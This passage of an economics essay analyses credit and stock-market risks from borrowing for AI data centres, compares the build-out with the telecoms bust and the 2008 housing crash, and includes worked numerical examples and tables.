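Lenders can also cause harm by refusing new loans, even if they have lost little on old ones. There is already some evidence of this for the weakest borrowers. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes an October article in *The Economist* on CoreWeave, whose five-year bonds had fallen 16% in price since July as their yield rose from 10% to 15%. The price of insuring its debt implied a chance of default above 60% within five years, or roughly 17% a year. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, but the cost of insurance still affects what lenders will offer.

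Even safe borrowers can exhaust demand for their bonds. Many bond funds limit how much they own of any one company. A $50 billion fund with a 2% limit, for example, can hold at most $1 billion of Amazon's bonds, and once it reaches that amount it can't buy more, however sound Amazon is. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists say AI companies' bond sales will continue for years and often come with little warning, which strains investors' portfolios. Funds that want to make room may sell other companies' bonds, which raises borrowing costs for businesses unrelated to AI.

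Project vehicles could add to a squeeze in several ways. BIS economists wrote in March that a vehicle might struggle to refinance, that private lenders might withdraw when conditions worsen, and that lenders might call on a platform company's guarantees. These could happen together if private lenders become nervous, with vehicles failing to refinance and guarantees coming due just as the platform companies also find it harder to borrow.

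Platform companies plan about $800 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and Furman found that new borrowing now pays for about a third of their spending, or some $267 billion. If that borrowing halved and the companies did not replace it, they would cut spending by roughly $133 billion, or around 0.4% of American output. The domestic effect would be smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that spending on data centres and chip factories had added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth since 2022, so a halt in that spending would also remove a source of growth.

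If lending stopped, the platform companies could soften the effect by paying out less to shareholders or selling shares, as Alphabet has done. Private credit funds could also keep lending in a panic, because their investors have often promised money that the managers have not yet called for. But the managers would not have to lend that money to data centres. A halt would hurt the specialist cloud companies first, since they have little cash and many have loans to refinance.

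### Falling share prices and household spending

A fall in share prices could do more damage to the economy than all the bad loans, because households spend less when their investments lose value. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose.

In Hepp's severe scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Foreign investors own nearly a fifth of American shares, so American households would lose about $8 trillion to $11 trillion and cut their spending by about $240 billion to $340 billion a year. The spending cut would equal 0.7% to 1.1% of American output and be more than twice Hepp's estimate of permanent losses on loans. By the same calculation, the $4 trillion that Nasdaq companies lost in November would have reduced spending by about $100 billion a year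 if prices had not partly recovered.

In late 2025, the Fed's market contacts thought that large enough falls in asset prices could slow the labour market further and tighten financial conditions, according to ABA Banking Journal. A year later, 52% of the contacts named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets as a threat, second only to AI. Such falls can also start in the bond market. *The Economist* attributed the October decline, which took the Nasdaq index back to its mid-May level, to worries about CoreWeave and other indebted AI companies.

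Two things would soften the blow. The richest tenth of American households own most of the shares, and they can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. Spending also adjusts over a year or two, which gives central banks time to cut interest rates, though recent inflation would make them reluctant. The effect outside the United States is harder to predict. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that the boom's effects on wealth differ across countries, so a bust would presumably hurt some much more than others.

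A fall in household spending could also affect the lenders. Platform companies can repay their debts without AI because they earn so much from advertising and retail, both of which depend on consumers. If households spent less, Google and Meta would sell fewer advertisements and Amazon fewer goods, in the same year that their AI investments disappointed. Their debts are small enough for them to survive this, but the income that reassures their lenders would not be entirely independent of the AI boom.

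### If AI succeeds

Lenders also face losses if AI does what its developers hope. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes how private credit grew quickly after 2020, partly by financing digital businesses. Private credit funds lent against these firms' cash flows and intangible assets, such as software and customer relationships. The value of those loans depends on how well the firms do, and AI may now compete with them.

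Suppose a software company has revenue of $150 million a year, costs of $100 million, and a $300 million loan at 10% interest. It can pay the $30 million of interest with $20 million to spare. Then competitors use AI to write similar software cheaply, and the company has to cut its prices by 15% to keep its customers. Its income before interest falls to $27.5 million, and it can no longer pay its lenders in full. The lenders can seize the software and the customer contracts, but the same competition has made these less valuable.

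BDCs have lent about $115 billion to software firms, or about a fifth of all their lending and more than 80% of their lending to technology companies, according to *AI disruption in private credit*. By July 2026 the uncertainty about these firms' revenue had not affected the loans, and neither the BDCs nor investors in their shares had priced software lending differently from other lending. Spreads had recently narrowed, which leaves lenders with less income to cover losses. As with the AI loans, this could mean that the risk is small or that lenders have not yet charged for it. BDC share prices have fallen since then, which may reflect doubt but could have other causes.

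The bulletin says low leverage and secured lending may limit the damage. American law lets a BDC borrow at most $2 for each $1 of its investors' money, and most borrow less. The bulletin also notes that a few large BDCs lend to the same group of borrowers. If one of them writes a shared loan down to 70 cents on the dollar, any that still value it at 95 cents will have to explain why.

Losses on loans to data centres and to software firms would usually come at different times. Weak demand for AI would hurt data centres but leave software firms with their business, while strong demand would fill the data centres and hurt software firms. A fund that holds both kinds of loan is therefore partly protected. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of loans, half of it financed with borrowed money, with 5% lent to AI firms and 20% to software firms. The table assumes that a bad outcome costs 30% of the AI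 loans or 15% of the software loans. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Loss on AI loans | Loss on software loans | Total | Share of investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 150 | 0 | 150 | 3% |
| AI succeeds and earns a lot | 0 | 300 | 300 | 6% |
| AI succeeds but becomes very cheap | 150 | 300 | 450 | 9% |

This fund loses more if AI succeeds than if it disappoints, because it has lent four times as much to software firms as to AI borrowers. The loss rates are guesses, but the result would reverse only if the percentage loss on AI loans were more than four times that on software loans.

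In the last outcome, lenders lose on both software and AI loans. AI would be good enough to take customers from software companies, but competition would drive its price so low that the labs could not pay for their data centres. That is plausible, because open-weight models already do some tasks for about a fifth of what closed models cost. However, low prices might attract enough use to keep the data centres full, which would partly offset them. The BIS's $200 billion of AI loans includes loans to many software firms, some of which may also borrow from BDCs, so adding the $115 billion to it could overstate lenders' possible losses.

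## Whether the telecoms bust or the housing crash is the better comparison

The telecoms bust did much less damage to the financial system than the housing crash. After the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, phone and network companies defaulted on tens of billions of dollars of debt, yet the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months and no large American bank failed. After the housing boom, mortgage losses forced governments in the United States and Europe to rescue banks, and the American recession lasted 18 months. People who expect shareholders to absorb the losses from an AI bust tend to cite telecoms, while those who fear a credit crisis tend to cite 2008.

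The telecoms bust is the closer comparison for AI's weaker borrowers and for most of the lenders. But the AI build-out is larger, and its collateral ages faster. Outsiders also find it harder to see who would lose, which makes the 2008 housing crash relevant too.

### How large each boom was

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) compares the platform companies' capital expenditure with the telecoms and housing booms as a share of American output. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, a fund manager that plans to lend against Nvidia's chips. The first row of the table gives his figures.

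| | Telecoms, to 2002 | Housing, to 2008 | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US output | 1.2% at the peak in 2000 | 6.6% at the peak in 2005 | 1.4% in 2025, about 3% forecast for 2027 to 2029 |
| Main borrowers | network companies, many without profits | households | platform companies, specialist cloud companies, project vehicles |
| Collateral | fibre networks, or none | houses | buildings and chips, or a stronger company's promise |
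| Main holders of the debt | bond funds, insurers, pension funds, banks | heavily indebted banks and investment banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | bond funds, insurers, pension funds, private credit funds, banks |

Even at its forecast level, the AI build-out would be less than half the size of the housing boom, but it is growing faster. Slok calculates that platform companies' spending will rise by 2.5 percentage points of output between 2023 and 2027, compared with 2.2 points for housing over about a decade and 0.4 for telecoms. Most of the AI increase was a forecast when he wrote in August, but the roughly $800 billion the companies plan to spend in 2026 is already about 2.5% of output.

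In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated a much smaller boom, with AI investment at about 1% of American output. That is similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large relative to their economies. The economists counted only data centres and chip factories built in the United States, whereas platform companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI. Their 1990s figure covers all business spending on computers, equipment and software, of which telecoms was only a part. AI investment can therefore be twice the size of the telecoms boom and half the size of the wider technology boom.

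Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), gives a similar figure of 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. At the high end, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average of 3.6% a year as larger than the railway, highway and telecoms booms. That holds only if developers build everything in the pipeline.

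In November the Federal Reserve wrote that the pace of the current cycle may soon pass that of the 1990s telecoms cycle, according to 樊. 财联社 reports that the Fed was looking at the cash companies spend on capital projects. AI spending was already ahead in 2025 by Slok's figures, so the Fed presumably counts different companies or outlays.

Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) went further than the data when it reported that AI had dwarfed the railway and internet booms. The BIS chart behind this claim shows how many times investment has multiplied from the low point before each boom. For example, investment that rises from 0.2% to 0.8% of output quadruples, while investment that rises from 4% to 6% grows by only half, even though the second increase is more than three times as large as a share of output.

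### How past booms ended

The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), part of its annual report, lists the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after earlier booms, but the falls varied widely. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy. This is consistent with Slok's description of the 2001 recession as the mildest since the Second World War, because Aldasoro and colleagues compared growth after each boom with growth during it. The American economy grew about 4% a year from 1994 to 2000 and 1% in 2001, so growth slowed sharply even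 though the recession was mild.

Slok argues that the speed of the reversal matters most. Home building fell from 6.2% of output in early 2006 to 3.0% by the end of 2008. If AI spending fell as fast as he expects it to rise, by about 0.85 percentage points of output a year, it would drop by some $270 billion in the first year. Part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers of chips and servers.

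### What happened in telecoms

A 1996 law opened America's local phone markets to competition, and dozens of new companies borrowed to build networks before they had many customers. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, said in November 2002 that telecoms companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion from 1998 to 2001. Lenders had thought the loans prudent, he explained, because the borrowers' shares were so valuable that the companies could always sell more to repay the debt. Then the share prices collapsed, and the companies could no longer raise money this way when they needed to.

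Many builders had also believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but far too slow to fill the networks. Meanwhile, better optical equipment let each strand of fibre carry much more traffic. By common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of the installed fibre in 2001.

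Defaults peaked in 2002 at about 13% of American high-yield bonds, according to the finance professor Edward Altman. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy that January with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

Equipment makers had lent to their own customers. By September 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, though they had drawn only part of it. One of these customers, Winstar, was a young company that sold wireless connections to office buildings. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance it another $90 million, and Lucent lost the loans it had made and a customer for its equipment.

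Lucent's promises came to about 24% of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's maximum guarantees of $118 billion are almost the same share of its annualized revenue, based on its latest quarter. However, Nvidia's profit would cover its guarantees in less than two quarters, while Lucent would have needed more than six years of its 2000 profit to cover its promises. Still, lenders shouldn't rely too much on a supplier's profits in good times. Lucent made about $1.2 billion in its 2000 financial year and lost $16 billion in the next.

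The telecoms bust did little damage to banks. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds held much of the debt, and banks had passed on part of their exposure through credit default swaps and pooled securities. Only 15 insured American banks failed in 2001 and 2002, compared with 297 in 2009 and 2010. The Fed also cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which helped home building hold up while business investment fell. Recent inflation would make such a large cut harder to repeat.

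### What happened in housing

American mortgage debt rose from $5.3 trillion in 2001 to $10.5 trillion in 2007, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Many of the new borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing, which worked as long as house prices rose. When prices fell by about 30%, millions of households owed more than their homes were worth.

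Losses on that scale would have hurt any lender, but these lenders had very little capital. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. In March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing the loans, and within days JPMorgan bought it with the Fed's help.

Losses then spread through several channels at once. The insurer AIG had insured about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities against default, mostly for banks. As prices fell, the banks demanded cash that AIG did not have, and the government committed up to $182 billion to save it. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money-market fund that held $785 million of its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Investors withdrew more than $300 billion from similar funds, which stopped buying companies' short-term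 debt. As a result, even companies with no connection to mortgages struggled to borrow the money they needed to pay wages and suppliers.

The housing crash differed from the 2002 telecoms bust partly in who ended up with the risk. Greenspan had praised credit default swaps for spreading telecoms losses among many holders. Before 2008, banks used the same contracts to pass the risk of mortgage losses to AIG, which took on so much of it that its weakness threatened them all.

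### Where telecoms fits AI, and where it doesn't

Specialist cloud companies resemble the telecoms start-ups of 1999 quite closely. They have borrowed to buy equipment before earning enough to replace it, they depend on a few customers, and one of their suppliers also finances them. OpenAI's plans depend on the assumption Greenspan described, that a highly valued company can always sell more shares. *Progress and peril* also identifies the engineering and construction firms that build the data centres as vulnerable, because their finances are comparatively weak.

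The platform companies are the main difference. Nothing in the telecoms boom quite matches the income they earn outside AI.

WorldCom is a reason for some caution, because it sold almost $12 billion of bonds in May 2001 and kept its investment-grade rating until about ten weeks before it went bankrupt. But it had inflated its profits by recording everyday fees to other phone companies as investment in its network instead of current costs. This raises reported profit and even operating cash flow, but not free cash flow, which is calculated after subtracting capital expenditure. Critics of today's chip depreciation also question reported profits, but nobody seriously disputes the cash that platform companies take in from search advertising or online shopping, and the worry is that they are spending all of it.

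Chips are worse collateral than fibre because they lose value faster. Suppose a $10 billion network and a $10 billion data-centre campus both sit idle for four years. If the fibre lasts 25 years, it has lost 16% of its life, so the network is still worth about $8.4 billion to someone who needs it. About $6.8 billion of the campus is computing equipment. If the equipment loses 35% of its value a year, it is worth $1.2 billion after four years, and the buildings and power connections bring the total to about $4 billion.

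The long life of telecoms cables did not protect lenders, though. Singapore Technologies Telemedia rescued Global Crossing by paying $250 million for 61.5% of it, which valued the whole company at about $400 million, less than 2% of the $22 billion of assets it had listed. The cables still worked, but there was far too much capacity and few buyers had money. The BIS working paper *The AI investment race* (2026) describes a similar danger for specialised AI hardware, in which companies that sell into a bust push prices down further and their losses grow with their debts. The paper models the labs and platform companies as competing for a few dominant positions, and estimates that the race leads them to invest about 50% more than is efficient. If this is right, roughly $270 billion of 2026's $800 billion of investment would be excess. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only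 a few winners will take most of the revenue.

Surplus fibre stayed in the ground after the telecoms bust and kept prices low for years. Surplus chips wear out or become obsolete, so an owner who can hold on to a good data centre building might find tenants again sooner than the telecoms companies found customers.

Today's AI companies also have far more customers for what they have built than the telecoms companies did, despite November's surplus of chips. Few telecoms start-ups could have shown lenders revenue comparable to the labs'.

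A fall in share prices would probably hurt households more than it did in 2001. *Progress and peril* found that the value of Americans' shares has more than doubled relative to income since 2010, and that households at most income levels hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in 1998.

### What AI debt shares with mortgages

The 2008 crash was so destructive because lenders had borrowed heavily and relied on funding that could be withdrawn quickly. AI lenders mostly lack these weaknesses, since private credit funds borrow little and lock in their investors' money. But AI debt resembles the mortgages of 2008 in that outsiders cannot easily trace the risk. In 2001 an investor could find most of a telecoms company's debts in its accounts, if the accounts were honest, whereas the $3 trillion of commitments that the Fed counted are mostly outside reported debt.

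Before 2008, banks also used vehicles that did not appear on their balance sheets. Citigroup's held mortgage securities and other assets. It had no legal obligation to rescue them, but in December 2007 it moved $49 billion of their assets onto its balance sheet because letting them fail would have damaged its reputation. A platform company might face the same choice over a project vehicle it could legally abandon. Citigroup had to decide quickly because its vehicles relied on short-term debt that investors refused to renew. Meta would have years to decide, since the bonds behind its Hyperion campus run until 2049.

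Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, is concerned about how far such links extend. Reuters reported that in August 2026 he asked whether the industry was becoming "another too big to fail". He described a chain of commitments from the data centre to its energy provider and the community it serves. If a town's power company builds a plant for a data centre and the data centre's tenant leaves, the town could be left paying for the plant, even if nobody there has lent to an AI company.

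The BIS warns in *Progress and peril* that a sharp repricing could still cause a corporate credit freeze. Shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply together, and the BIS gives two examples, the 2008 crisis and March 2020. Both times, investors everywhere wanted cash at once. Telecoms defaults never caused such a rush for cash, and an AI bust would do so only if it frightened lenders well beyond the industry.
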